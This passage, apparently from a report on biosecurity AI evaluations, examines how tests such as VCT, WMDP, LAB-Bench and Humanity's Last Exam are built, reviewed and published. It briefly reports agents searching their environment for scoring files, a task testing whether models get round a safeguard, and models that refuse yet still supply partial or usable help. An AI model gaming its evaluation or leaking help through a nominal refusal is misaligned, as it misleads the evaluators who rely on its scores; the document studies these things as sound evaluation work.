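SecureBio followed VCT with two tests on the same pattern, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT). It also built World Class Bio, which has a different format and purpose. The table draws on SecureBio's April 2026 assessment and on the details Reflection AI gives about the current releases.

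| Test | What it covers | How the scope was set | Format | Current size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Practical virology, especially troubleshooting | Methods with dual-use potential and close relatives; the most hazardous material left out | Multiple-response, many with images | 279 questions |
| MBCT | Routine molecular biology methods | An expert panel chose methods essential to any molecular biology laboratory | Multiple-response, text only | 200 questions |
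| HPCT | Practical work with certain human viruses | An expert panel chose pathogens of especially high concern for misuse | Multiple-response, text only | 100 questions |
| World Class Bio | Advanced biology that only a handful of experts know | A broad range of advanced fields, including experimental design | Free answers with a rubric | 96 questions |

In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai explains that each test should measure one specific capability, so that evaluators can combine tests to cover a particular kind of attack. The first three tests fit together in this way. VCT leaves out general molecular biology, which MBCT covers, while HPCT applies the same kind of practical question to the pathogens that worry experts most. A model that did well on MBCT but badly on HPCT would be able to help with general laboratory work but would be less help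 with those pathogens.

VCT and HPCT overlap, however. SecureBio lists virus isolation, genetic manipulation, tissue culture and troubleshooting as topics of both, and they use the same scoring rule. High scores on both are therefore weaker evidence than high scores on two unrelated tests.

Researchers often have to interpret a photograph of cells or a gel before they can work out what went wrong, and 221 of the original 322 VCT questions include an image. The current release has 172 questions with images and 107 with text only. Reflection AI used only the text-only questions and warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the full test. Comparing two published VCT scores therefore requires checking which release and which questions each developer used.

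World Class Bio targets much rarer knowledge. Its rubrics list what an answer must and must not contain. The 96 questions are spread across 46 research scenarios, with one to six questions each, so one misread scenario could lead to several wrong answers. The test better matches the fear that a model could replace world-leading specialists than the fear that it could coach a novice, who would probably run into the ordinary problems in VCT and MBCT first.

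Epoch AI considered VCT substantially more informative about real-world risk than WMDP and LAB-Bench, the other two public sets that companies used most. It compared many WMDP questions to a science quiz. VCT instead covers the tacit knowledge that someone working with animal viruses would need.

### Planted errors and real ones

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a broad set of questions about biological research. Companies often use the part called ProtocolQA. For this part, FutureHouse took published laboratory protocols, introduced errors, and used multiple-choice questions to test whether models could find them. The answer key is clear because whoever planted the error knows what it is.

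Epoch AI points out that the planted errors may not resemble the ones people make in practice, and that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. The yeast example illustrates the first problem. A question writer might change the temperature in a yeast protocol from 30 °C to 60 °C, which a model could spot from general knowledge. A real student is more likely to follow a protocol that has no errors to spot and still get too little yeast, because the protocol's author didn't think to mention that an overfilled flask lets in too little air.

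The second criticism is right about the planted error. But someone with the correct protocol can still make mistakes when using it, and a model that understands the purpose of each step should be better at finding them. ProtocolQA is reasonable evidence of that understanding, but weaker evidence that a model could rescue a failed experiment.

Later sets address parts of the criticism. FutureHouse's revised benchmark, LABBench2, replaced multiple choice with free answers. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench on unpublished protocols, so a model cannot recall the correct version. But Sivakumar and colleagues point out that experts still create the error scenarios in that set. In BioLP-bench, another set of protocol questions, the model likewise has to find a critical mistake in each protocol.

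Sivakumar and colleagues at Benchling, which makes software that scientists use to record experiments, took their tasks from real laboratory work instead. They compared published protocols with the versions that scientists had adapted for their own experiments, and turned the differences into questions and rubrics. At least two scientists with PhDs rated each task, and the team kept only tasks with high ratings for relevance, scientific accuracy and overall quality. The final 149 tasks come from 96 protocols. Only 29 are mainly about troubleshooting, while more involve checking a plan or interpreting a measurement. This suggests that a set made entirely of planted errors would miss much of what scientists need help with.

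Real changes have their own drawback because, as Sivakumar and colleagues note, scientists adapt protocols partly to fit the reagents and instruments they have. Another laboratory might sensibly have made a different change, so what one scientist did is not necessarily the best answer. Expert review should catch the worst cases. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on requests that people actually sent to a scientific AI agent, describes both projects as giving up a clean answer key to get closer to real scientific work. BenchBench-Protocol also covers ordinary biology and has no threat model, so it is better seen as a demonstration of how to write realistic items than as a test of dangerous capabilities.

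### Tasks that a model carries out

Every format described so far ends when the model answers. Cai describes this as a limitation of VCT, which measures only a single exchange. Models now run programs, search the web and check their own work, and someone planning harm could have them do all of this. Liu and colleagues built ABC-Bench to test what a model can do with such tools.

They set out seven design principles. A benchmark of this kind should measure dual-use capabilities with as little information hazard as possible, and test models as agents with suitable tools. Its tasks should be varied and correspond to steps on a path to harm. Scoring should be objective and repeatable, preferably by a program that checks the finished work. The benchmark should also be quick enough to run on each new model and include precisely described human baselines.

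Two of the three ABC-Bench tasks involve designing DNA on a computer, and one of these tests whether a model can get round a safeguard. In the third, the model writes code for a robot that handles liquids in a laboratory. The model receives instructions and software, then submits a result. Each task has up to ten variations. SecureBio explains in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* that it chose steps that were technically demanding and measurable. Some important steps are hard to score automatically, so a benchmark built this way will tend to leave them out.

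Liu and colleagues checked the robot task, a computer-based test, against results in a laboratory. They had an OpenAI model write code to assemble DNA from a commercial kit. A human assistant loaded the code onto a robot and passed any error messages back to the model. All three attempts produced the intended DNA, a better success rate than the model had achieved in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model did not always check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory it had to keep correcting the code until it ran. Three attempts at a standard procedure are limited evidence, but they show that an automated score can understate what a model achieves when a person runs its code and reports the errors.

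Tool-using tasks are harder to interpret in other ways. All three involve programming in Python, and SecureBio found that human experts fell behind models most consistently in coding. A model's lead over biologists may therefore owe as much to programming as to biology. The tasks are also difficult to score objectively. For the task about a safeguard, Reflection AI used three language models as a jury with a rubric, and its own model, Beam, got little or no credit when it tried approaches the rubric did not cover.

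An agent can also search for the answer key, which a model answering an ordinary multiple-choice question cannot do. Reflection AI found that Beam and another model, Inkling 1T, searched their working environment for files that might reveal how they would be scored, but found nothing useful. Refusals by agents are also harder to classify. SecureBio reports that when GPT-5.5 refused to help with the safeguard task, it still typically submitted a partly correct answer. Evaluators then have to decide whether to count that as a refusal.

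RAND, a US research organisation, notes that few benchmarks examine whether agents can choose and use specialised biological software. ABLE, a second set from SecureBio, tests this with nine tasks along a protein design workflow, from planning to checking the finished design.

Computer-security testing has also moved from questions to tasks. WMDP covers the subject with multiple-choice questions, but developers now also use sets such as Cybench, which appears in a company safety policy quoted by Stelling and colleagues. Cybench has 40 professional-level "capture the flag" challenges in areas such as cryptography, web security and forensics. The model typically has to find hidden text by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system or solving a technical puzzle. A program can check the answer without a rubric or an expert grader.

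The general reason for the change, according to Liu and colleagues, is that factual questions reveal little about whether a model can complete complex work. The case is even stronger in computer security, because real attacks also take place on computers. A test can be a small version of an attack, whereas a biology task on a computer stops before the laboratory work begins. But these challenges share a weakness with ProtocolQA, because someone designed each one to have a solution, and an attacker facing a real network has no guarantee of a way in.

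## Having other experts check that the answers are right

For most biology and chemistry questions, we rely on the judgment of the specialist who wrote the answer, whereas a program can confirm that a model found the hidden text in a security challenge. Specialists make mistakes, remember outdated findings and write ambiguously, so most projects ask someone else to check. "Reviewed by experts" can mean anything from a colleague's quick read to several days of work, depending on what the reviewers had to check and how independent they were.

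### What there is to check

A reviewer can check whether the answer in the key is correct, whether any other answer is defensible, and whether the question is clearly worded and relevant to the threat. A question with a correct answer can still be unclear or irrelevant to the threat.

The key for the single-answer yeast question is C, the shaken flask. If the author had entered D by mistake, anyone who grows yeast would notice. If the author had instead replaced option B with "Bubble air through the liquid", B and C would both be good answers, but a reviewer who only considered whether C was correct would approve the question. If the author had forgotten to mention the airlock and the full bottle, a reviewer could not tell whether the yeast lacked air.

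Checking whether a question is relevant takes different expertise from checking its answer. A yeast biologist can confirm the answer key without knowing whether an amateur attacker would have trouble with air, and someone who studies attackers may know that but be unable to judge the biology. A project that sends every question to two biologists has probably not checked relevance, however careful the biologists are.

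In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. They judged each question and its answer separately, and used the question writer's explanation mainly as a clue that something was wrong. They list five types of defect in questions, such as a false premise or a missing condition, and four in answers, such as an incomplete answer or one too vague to verify. They list another ten in explanations. A faulty explanation can accompany a correct answer, so counting every defect as a wrong answer would exaggerate the number of wrong answers.

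### Degrees of independence

An independent reviewer must at least be someone other than the author. A colleague will catch slips and clumsy sentences, but people on the same team often share training, favourite textbooks and a deadline. A reviewer from another organisation has less in common with the author, though both may still rely on the same mistaken review article.

Reviewers can also work blind, answering each question before they see the official answer. Someone who sees "C" first can easily find reasons why C is right, especially late in a long list of questions. Blind review takes longer. Its results are also harder to interpret, because a mismatch may be the reviewer's mistake instead of the author's.

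Finally, a reviewer may have a stake in the result. An author who is paid for each accepted question has a reason to defend it. A company might prefer its model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and well on a test of general science. A reviewer can have one kind of separation without the others, so readers need to know about each. For example, an outside expert may have seen the answer key, while a close colleague of the author may have worked without it.

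### Two short accounts

Li and colleagues report that at least two experts from different organisations checked every WMDP question. For 4,157 questions, that is more than 8,300 checks, in addition to a separate review for sensitive content. But they describe the correctness check in a single sentence, without saying whether the experts answered blind, how often they disagreed or how many questions changed as a result.

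Some doubtful answer keys got through review. One harmless question is about why historians find it hard to tell natural epidemics from deliberate attacks. Options A and C each give plausible reasons, and option D is "Both A and C". The key lists A as the correct answer, but D looks at least as defensible. A reviewer who checked only whether A was true would have approved the key.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents refuse dangerous biological work without also refusing legitimate work. A team of 14 experts wrote its 107 tasks. Of these, 61 are routine analyses adapted from published research, and 46 are fictional requests with a hazard hidden in the attached data. The tasks then went through internal peer review for technical accuracy and suitability.

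Internal reviewers can confirm that a concealed hazard is real, but they are less likely to question their team's shared view of what a model should refuse, which is part of the answer key. Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that a refusal test has no single correct answer. Yet in one version of the test, a model passes a concealed-hazard task only if it refuses and names at least one of the risks a human reviewer assigned to it. Another group of experts might have assigned different risks. Outsiders would have trouble checking this because the team has released only two of the tasks and restricts access to the full set.

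### GPQA

A set of ordinary science questions has one of the best-documented review procedures. David Rein and colleagues published it in *GPQA: A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark* (2023). The writers had PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry, or were studying for one. Each question went through five steps:

1. An expert wrote a question with four options and explained the answer.
2. A second expert in the same field answered it, then read the explanation and suggested improvements.
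3. The writer revised the question.
4. A third expert answered the revised version.
5. Three people with expertise in other fields tried to answer it, with unrestricted access to the web but no AI assistants.

The experts who checked the questions got 65% of them right. When Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards, the figure rose to 74%. The non-experts got 34%, although they spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

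A reviewer's blind answer alone is not enough to judge an answer key, as the gap between 65% and 74% shows. In many mismatches the reviewer was wrong, and admitted this after reading the explanation. The remaining 26% cannot all be wrong keys, since an expert may lack the narrow knowledge a question needs without realising it. But reviewers who had read the explanation were no longer blind, and some may have been persuaded to drop a good objection, in which case 74% is too high.

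The non-experts' low scores show that answering a question takes more than searching and general intelligence. But non-experts would also score low if the answer key were wrong, so only the experts' answers can distinguish a hard question from a faulty one.

### Measuring how far reviewers agree

Suppose two reviewers independently mark 100 questions as sound or flawed.

| | Second reviewer: sound | Second reviewer: flawed |
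|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: sound** | 84 | 6 |
| **First reviewer: flawed** | 6 | 4 |

The two reviewers agree on 84 + 4 questions, so their raw agreement is 88%. But each reviewer called 90% of the questions sound, and two people choosing at random at that rate would agree on 82% of them. They would both say "sound" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both say "flawed" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

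κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, so the reviewers were only a third of the way from chance agreement (0) to perfect agreement (1). If each had called half the questions flawed and they had still disagreed on 12, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. Kappa therefore depends on how common flaws are as well as on the reviewers' skill, and the full table is more informative than either kappa or the percentage agreement.

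The table also allows a rough estimate of how many flaws both reviewers missed. The second reviewer caught four of the ten flaws that the first one found, or 40%. If the second reviewer's ten flaws are likewise 40% of all the flaws in the set, the total is about 25. Together the two found 16, so about nine would remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, from how many marked animals they catch a second time. The estimate assumes that every flagged question really is flawed and that the reviewers miss flaws independently of each other. If both learned the subject from the same book, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and more than nine will remain.

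High agreement between experts shows that the questions have answers trained people can converge on, but it does not prove that the answer keys are right, since two experts can share an outdated belief.

### What happens when disputed questions go

The simplest way to handle a disputed question is to discard it. Rein and colleagues did this in stages. Their largest set has 546 questions and their main set has 448. The strictest set, GPQA Diamond, has 198, just over a third of the largest. They chose these mainly because both experts got them right and most non-experts got them wrong.

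Discarding disputed questions makes a test more reliable by removing wrong answer keys, but it also changes what the test measures, because experts disagree more about some subjects than others. Suppose a test has 60 questions on textbook facts and 40 on experiments that went wrong, and experts dispute 5% of the first group and 40% of the second. Dropping every disputed question removes 3 textbook questions and 16 on failed experiments, which cuts the second group's share of the test from 40% to about 30%. This is a serious drawback for a dangerous-capability evaluation, since attackers often lack practical troubleshooting knowledge.

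Keeping only the questions that reviewers answered correctly also makes experts look better than they are, because those reviewers will have a perfect score on what is left. To measure expert performance fairly, a team needs people who took no part in choosing the questions.

Zhai and colleagues tried to discard fewer questions when they reviewed Humanity's Last Exam. They found 668 of its 2,500 questions usable without changes. For questions that seemed repairable, two outside teams of experts each proposed a correction that kept what the question was meant to test, and internal experts chose or combined the proposals. This process repaired 1,143 questions. The other 689 stayed in the release as "uncertain", each with a note on the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it. Users can calculate a model's score with and without the uncertain questions, and later reviewers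 can start from the notes.

### Questions that models answered without seeing them

A question can have a correct answer key, clear wording and only one defensible answer and still fail to test knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found this problem in WMDP. They wanted to know whether a model trained without text on dual-use biology would remain ignorant of the subject, so they needed a test that an ignorant model would fail.

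Researchers gave three openly available models the four answer options from each WMDP biology question but left out the question itself. The models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. All three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions, or about 32%.

If three models guessed independently among four options, all three would be right on about 1,273 × (1/4)³ ≈ 20 questions. A stricter comparison uses the scores these models actually achieved. If each model's correct answers were spread independently over the set, all three would be right on about 1,273 × 0.5467 × 0.5138 × 0.5012 ≈ 179 questions. They were all right on more than twice that many, because something about the options in those questions gave the answer away to all three.

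Length was one clue, since always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Question writers tend to qualify the right answer to make it strictly true and to write the wrong ones quickly. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for at least one of the models, Llama 3.3, which had the highest score of the three. Its developer reports that its training data ended in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

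Checking the key does not reveal this kind of shortcut. In the yeast question, C and D are about equally long, so length doesn't give away the answer. Suppose the author had extended C to "Move the liquid to a large, loosely covered flask and shake it throughout, so that oxygen dissolves and the yeast can break the sugar down completely." The key would still be correct, and a careful reviewer might even welcome the extra precision. The reviewer reads the question, works out the answer and finds it among the options. A model looking for a shortcut ignores the question and compares the options with each other, which a reviewer has no reason to do. One long answer also means little by itself, because the pattern appears only across hundreds of questions, and reviewers usually see them one at a time.

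Shortcuts can also come from the content of the options, not just their style. Often only one option is a true statement about biology, so a model with some knowledge of biology can pick it without seeing the question. The results O'Brien and colleagues report for their own models suggest that this happened here.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 shortcut questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
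| Trained on unfiltered text | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Trained with the strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Trained with the weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

Removing biology from the training text with the strong filter lowered the score on the 405 questions from 73% to 49%, so those questions do measure some knowledge. The filter should have made little difference if they rewarded only a habit such as choosing long answers. But they also contain clues that let even a fairly ignorant model score about twice the chance level.

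O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions and kept the other 868. The three guessing models would have scored roughly 27% to 34% on the remaining questions, based on subtracting the shared successes from each model's total, so this removed most of their advantage but not quite all of it. The unfiltered model scored almost ten percentage points lower on the smaller set than on the full one, which is a large correction for a test that people use to judge how much dangerous biology a model knows.

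The team also made a second version that never shows the options together. It measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, so the model can't compare the options. They had to leave out 197 questions that make sense only when all the options are visible, such as those with "all of the above". Testing the options without the question takes much less work than either fix, and an author can do it before sending the questions to a human reviewer.

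### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has many expert-written questions in biology and chemistry, and outsiders have checked their answers more thoroughly than the answers to most dangerous-capability tests. It is not itself a dangerous-capability evaluation, because it excludes material on weapons of mass destruction.

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the test's contributors (2026) describe how they made it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 people wrote questions and competed for a share of $500,000, including $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions. A question went to review only if leading models failed it. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions had met this condition and went to reviewers with graduate degrees. The reviewers mainly checked whether questions followed the guidelines,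 and the organisers did not expect them to verify every explanation in full. According to the earlier preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers did not have to verify an explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

This was a risky combination, because selecting questions that models get wrong also selects questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and models answer 90% of the other 950 correctly but never match a wrong key. The filter then keeps 95 questions with correct keys and all 50 with wrong keys, raising the share of wrong keys from 5% to 34%. Removing questions that non-experts can answer with a search engine has a similar effect, since a non-expert who finds the right answer will not match a wrong key. Any project that filters for difficulty needs its most careful review after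 filtering.

In 2025 FutureHouse, the organisation behind LAB-Bench, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Using human experts and its own AI research tools, it estimated that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the answers directly conflicted with evidence in peer-reviewed papers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported the finding and FutureHouse's release of a smaller, vetted set of questions.

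FutureHouse's examples show different kinds of failure. One question asked how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment. The listed answer was one hour, which seems to be wrong. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the official standard as applying that limit to vials, whereas the contents of an ampoule should be used at once. Another question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The listed answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which laboratories have made only about five atoms. FutureHouse objected that published accounts of the Earth's noble gases leave it out and that it would probably be a solid. This is a trick question, because the answer depends on what counts as a noble gas and as part of the Earth.

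The benchmark's makers replied with lower estimates. They had recruited students from leading US universities to solve samples of 200 questions in full, and the organisers, the question's author and the auditors had discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After two rounds of corrections, the makers estimated expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole public set. A further review of biology, chemistry and health questions found about 18%, which rose to 25% if a question counted as disputed when only one expert dissented.

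Most of the difference between 18% and 29% therefore seems to come from who makes the final decision. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI argue that a single reviewer rejects answers too readily. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed an answer using a decades-old paper or a basic concept that others had overlooked. Some questions also draw on the question writer's own experiments, which a literature search may not be able to verify. These points are fair and apply equally to virology questions based on unwritten laboratory experience.

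The makers also say that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the given options, so a reviewer should not expect the answer to be correct without them. This defence can apply only to the 24% of questions that are multiple choice. The rest require an exact answer.

Everyone in this dispute had a stake. Question authors had prizes and co-authorship to protect when they defended their questions, and the organisers had a flagship benchmark to protect. FutureHouse makes AI tools for searching the scientific literature, and it noticed the problem while testing them on the questions. The two headline figures also measure different things. An answer can hold up in a discussion with its author and still conflict with published evidence, so 18% is closer to an estimate of wrong or indefensible answers, and 25% to 29% is closer to an estimate of those a competent expert would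 contest. Since the benchmark's makers required answers to be unambiguous, the higher range is a fair criticism even if many of the contested answers are true.

The later check by Zhai and colleagues does not settle the dispute. After the corrections, eight leading models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they would make up roughly 18% to 33% of the set. That range includes both sides' estimates, but it covers all subjects. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops its own models, and they used repeated answers from several models to identify suspicious answer keys. Human experts made the final decisions, but a procedure that focuses on questions models "fail" will tend to find errors whose correction raises the models' scores.

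### How wrong keys distort a score

If 18 of 100 answer keys are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer will score 82%, because it will lose a point on each question with a wrong key. The table adds a second model that gives the true answer to 80% of the questions, spread evenly over the set, and whose wrong answers never match a wrong key.

| Share of wrong keys | Perfect model's score | Score of a model that knows 80% |
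|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% |
| 15.4% | 84.6% | 67.7% |
| 18% | 82% | 65.6% |
| 29% | 71% | 56.8% |

In a test of dangerous knowledge, these errors are unsafe because they can hide a model's skill. Suppose a developer has decided that a score below 60% rules out expert skill, as in the sample disclosure by McCaslin and colleagues. If 29% of the keys are wrong, a model that knows 80% of the material would score below 60%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it lacks expert skill. To reach 60%, a model would need to answer about 85% of the questions with correct keys correctly.

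Multiple-response questions are especially vulnerable to expert error, because misjudging a single statement makes the answer key wrong for the whole question. If experts misjudge 2% of statements independently, about 8% of four-statement questions and 18% of ten-statement questions will have a faulty key. A review could therefore report 98% accuracy per statement even though a model that judged every statement correctly would be marked wrong on nearly a fifth of the ten-statement questions.

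Wrong keys matter more as models improve. If 15% of a set's keys are wrong, a model that scores 20% still loses most of its points through its own mistakes, but wrong keys may account for up to three quarters of the points lost by a model that scores 80%. Differences between the best models may then mostly reflect which of them happen to repeat the keys' errors. For example, FutureHouse traced the one-hour answer about ampoules to a possible source, a misleading set of slides online, and found that AI research tools often gave the same answer. Under that key, a tool that relied on the slides would get the point, while one that interpreted the standard correctly would not.

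Shortcuts raise scores and wrong answer keys lower them, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. Still, a test's average score could look normal even if a third of its questions were open to guessing and a fifth had wrong keys. Checking for both problems requires a test with the question text removed, to find the guessable questions, and experts with enough time to solve the questions themselves, to find the wrong keys.

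## Checking for sensitive content and deciding what to publish

A question can have a correct answer key and clear wording and still be unsafe to publish. Questions closer to an attacker's real problem measure the danger better, but their answers would also help an attacker more. Suppose again that yeast is a weapon and that growing it by the tonne is the hard part. The most informative question would describe a huge tank that keeps failing and ask for the cause. Publishing that question with its answer would show an attacker how to diagnose the failure. A question about why yeast needs oxygen wouldn't help an attacker, but a model could answer it correctly and still be no help with the tank.

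### WMDP's sensitivity review

Li and colleagues began screening before anyone had written a question. They consulted outside biosecurity experts about which areas of biology to cover, and chose areas where public questions were unlikely to add much risk. Once the questions existed, the review had four steps:

1. Domain experts flagged any question they thought contained sensitive information.
2. The team removed the flagged questions immediately.
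3. Two further experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content.
4. Outside lawyers helped the team assess the release against US export-control rules.

The experts flagged questions based on their own ideas of what is risky, not a shared definition. Discussions showed that most of the worries were about biology and chemistry, so the team added the cross-check for those questions but not for the computer security ones. The lawyers considered two sets of rules, one on weapons and related technical data and the other on dual-use goods and technology. Such rules can matter for a benchmark because people abroad can download it.

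Extra reviewers catch more sensitive questions but also discard more harmless ones. If each expert noticed 70% of the sensitive questions and wrongly objected to 5% of the harmless ones, a single expert would miss 30% of the sensitive questions. If one objection were enough to remove a question, three experts working independently would miss only about 3% but would discard about 14% of the harmless questions. The discarded harmless questions would probably be the ones that look most dangerous, which are often the most useful for the test. Li and colleagues do not say what happened when the two cross-checkers disagreed.

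Checking questions one at a time can also miss hazards that come from combining them. For this reason, Ackerman and colleagues published only samples of the tasks in their schema and withheld the full, ordered list. In WMDP's review, only the legal assessment considered the publication as a whole.

### Why WMDP has two totals

WMDP had 4,157 questions when Li and colleagues announced it. The version they published in conference proceedings later in 2024 has 3,668. Nearly all of the difference is in two fields.

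| Field | Announced version | Later version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 | 247 |
| Computer security | 2,225 | 1,987 | 238 |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 | 4 |
| **Total** | **4,157** | **3,668** | **489** |

The paper does not explain the change. Removing duplicates or weak questions would explain it better than a second round of sensitivity checks, though both explanations are guesses. The team's worries centred on biology and chemistry, but chemistry lost only four questions, three on general knowledge and one on purification, while computer security lost 238.

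A reader comparing two WMDP scores needs to know which version each developer used. The biology part shrank by 16% between versions, so the same model could score differently on each.

### What the 122 private questions show

Li and colleagues compared their proxy questions with the 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive. Two open models scored about the same on one set as on the other, both before and after unlearning, which is extra training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model.

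Their unlearning method trains the model on two collections of text, one hazardous and one ordinary. On hazardous text, the training pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern, so the later stages of the model can't process the text as well. On ordinary text, it keeps the activity close to what it was before training. On the public biology questions, this lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

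The latest version of the paper reports the comparison between WMDP and the private questions for only one model, Zephyr-7B. Li and colleagues conclude from this comparison that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. With 122 questions and a score near 64%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the private questions could be noticeably harder for the model without the comparison showing it. After unlearning, the model was close to guessing on both sets, so its scores would be similar even if the private questions were harder.

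A more basic problem is that unlearning removed ordinary virology knowledge along with the hazardous kind. It cut Zephyr-7B's score on the virology questions in MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge, from 52.4% to 25.9%. The model kept most of its general biology knowledge, and its college biology score fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%. Scores on a quiz about harmless virology would therefore have fallen along with scores on the private questions, even though such a quiz doesn't measure weapons knowledge.

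The two sets also share their origins. The text used for unlearning included the papers behind the public biology questions, and some of the private questions may have come from the same papers. If the private questions had the kind of giveaway answer options that O'Brien and colleagues found in the public ones, that would also have made the scores more similar.

The comparison supports a narrower claim, that unlearning aimed at WMDP's topics also removed knowledge of closely related, more sensitive biology, at least in models of that generation. To show that the public score tracks hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues would need to test many models of different strengths and check that those with higher public scores also do better on the private questions. They would need separate evidence for chemistry and computer security, since all 122 private questions are on biology.

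### Real agents or safer substitutes

To limit information hazards, many question sets avoid the pathogens that governments once developed as weapons or now regulate most strictly, and ask about safer relatives instead. A question about a difficult step in working with a harmless bacterium can test much of the same skill and does less damage if it becomes public.

Ackerman and colleagues accept the motive but doubt that results for one organism apply to another, because the kinds of public information that models learn from differ by organism. A model's performance on questions about *E. coli*, a standard laboratory bacterium, may not reliably predict its performance on questions about plague.

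SecureBio left the most hazardous material out of VCT, its virology test, but asked about viruses of high concern in HPCT, its test on human pathogens. HPCT's questions are about the agents of concern, so the test does not rely on the assumption that Ackerman and colleagues object to.

However, models are more likely to refuse questions about the real agents than questions about substitutes. According to SecureBio, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of HPCT questions. Evaluators can score only the questions a model answers, but those may not be typical of the set. Using substitutes can therefore make the measurement more complete, although it measures a slightly different capability.

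Current scores do not settle the dispute. An early version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on VCT and 64.7% on HPCT, but this doesn't show that it knows more about the dangerous viruses, because the questions are different and many in VCT include images, while HPCT is text only. A fair comparison would ask the same question about two organisms. B3, the benchmark based on the schema for bacterial attacks, allows this because users can change the bacterium. In their pilot, Ackerman and colleagues ran one batch of prompts with the originally assigned bacteria and another with three of the most dangerous species assigned at random. They then merged the answers to cover a wider range of bacteria. Comparing experts' ratings of the two batches prompt by prompt would show how much the substitution matters.

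The objection is a good reason for doubt, but we won't know the size of the error until someone publishes such a comparison. The objection is probably most serious for questions about obtaining an agent or about its history, where the organism matters most, and less serious for routine techniques that work similarly on many species.

### How much to release

Researchers have little agreed guidance on when to disclose hazardous information. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) describes a toolkit that the Meselson Center at RAND developed to fill this gap. Teams that write question sets have tried several arrangements.

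| What the authors release | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the key | Every question and answer | Attackers and companies collecting training data can read it too |
| Everything, but only to vetted users | Everything, if the authors grant access | The authors choose their own critics |
| Prompts without an answer key | Relevance, wording and coverage | The prompts still show what to ask |
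| Redacted examples | The general style of the questions | The authors choose the examples |
| A statement by an outside reviewer | Who reviewed the set and what they concluded | Readers have to trust the reviewer |

Full publication lets people with no connection to the authors find faults in the questions. O'Brien and colleagues had the whole WMDP set, so they could show that models picked the right answer to hundreds of its biology questions without seeing the questions. A similar fault in a private set could go unnoticed for years. But full publication is acceptable only for questions whose most sensitive content has been removed, so the sets that are easiest to check tend to be the least direct tests of dangerous capabilities.

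Ackerman and colleagues published the categories and elements of their schema but share the full list of 117 tasks only with vetted users. Outsiders can therefore criticize the overall structure but cannot tell whether an important task is missing, which is the criticism that would matter most.

Leaving out the answer key, as Ackerman and colleagues did in B3, removes the most dangerous part of an item, but an amateur can still learn from a well-chosen prompt which problem to worry about. This protection also weakens as models improve. Experts judged most of the answers in the B3 pilot to be mostly accurate, and an attacker who can get such answers from an open model has little need for the answer key.

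Redaction can remove the dangerous details from an example and still preserve its point. In one of SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 declined to recommend a protein design tool for a dual-use purpose but then named several suitable tools. SecureBio quotes the answer but replaces the purpose and the tools with descriptions in brackets. Readers can see that the refusal failed, but they have to trust SecureBio that the tools were suitable.

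Sometimes the results are more sensitive than the questions. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of the model in their pilot because it rarely refused, and publishing its results could have pointed attackers towards it. Withholding the name protects the public from that misuse, but other researchers cannot repeat the test on the same model.

If the authors cannot publish the full set, an outside reviewer who has read it can vouch for it. Readers already have to trust the legal step in WMDP's review in this way, because they learn that lawyers were involved but not what they advised. But a single reviewer is a poor replacement for open criticism. Competent experts can differ widely on how many answers are wrong, as they did over Humanity's Last Exam, and a reader who sees only one reviewer's approval will not know that any answers were in dispute.

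For proxy questions like those in WMDP, the benefit of open criticism probably outweighs the small added hazard of publishing them. Restricted access makes sense for questions about high-concern agents or complete attack plans, where the hazard is greater, but the authors should still give access to some reviewers who have no stake in the question set and are free to publish their objections.

### Leakage into training data

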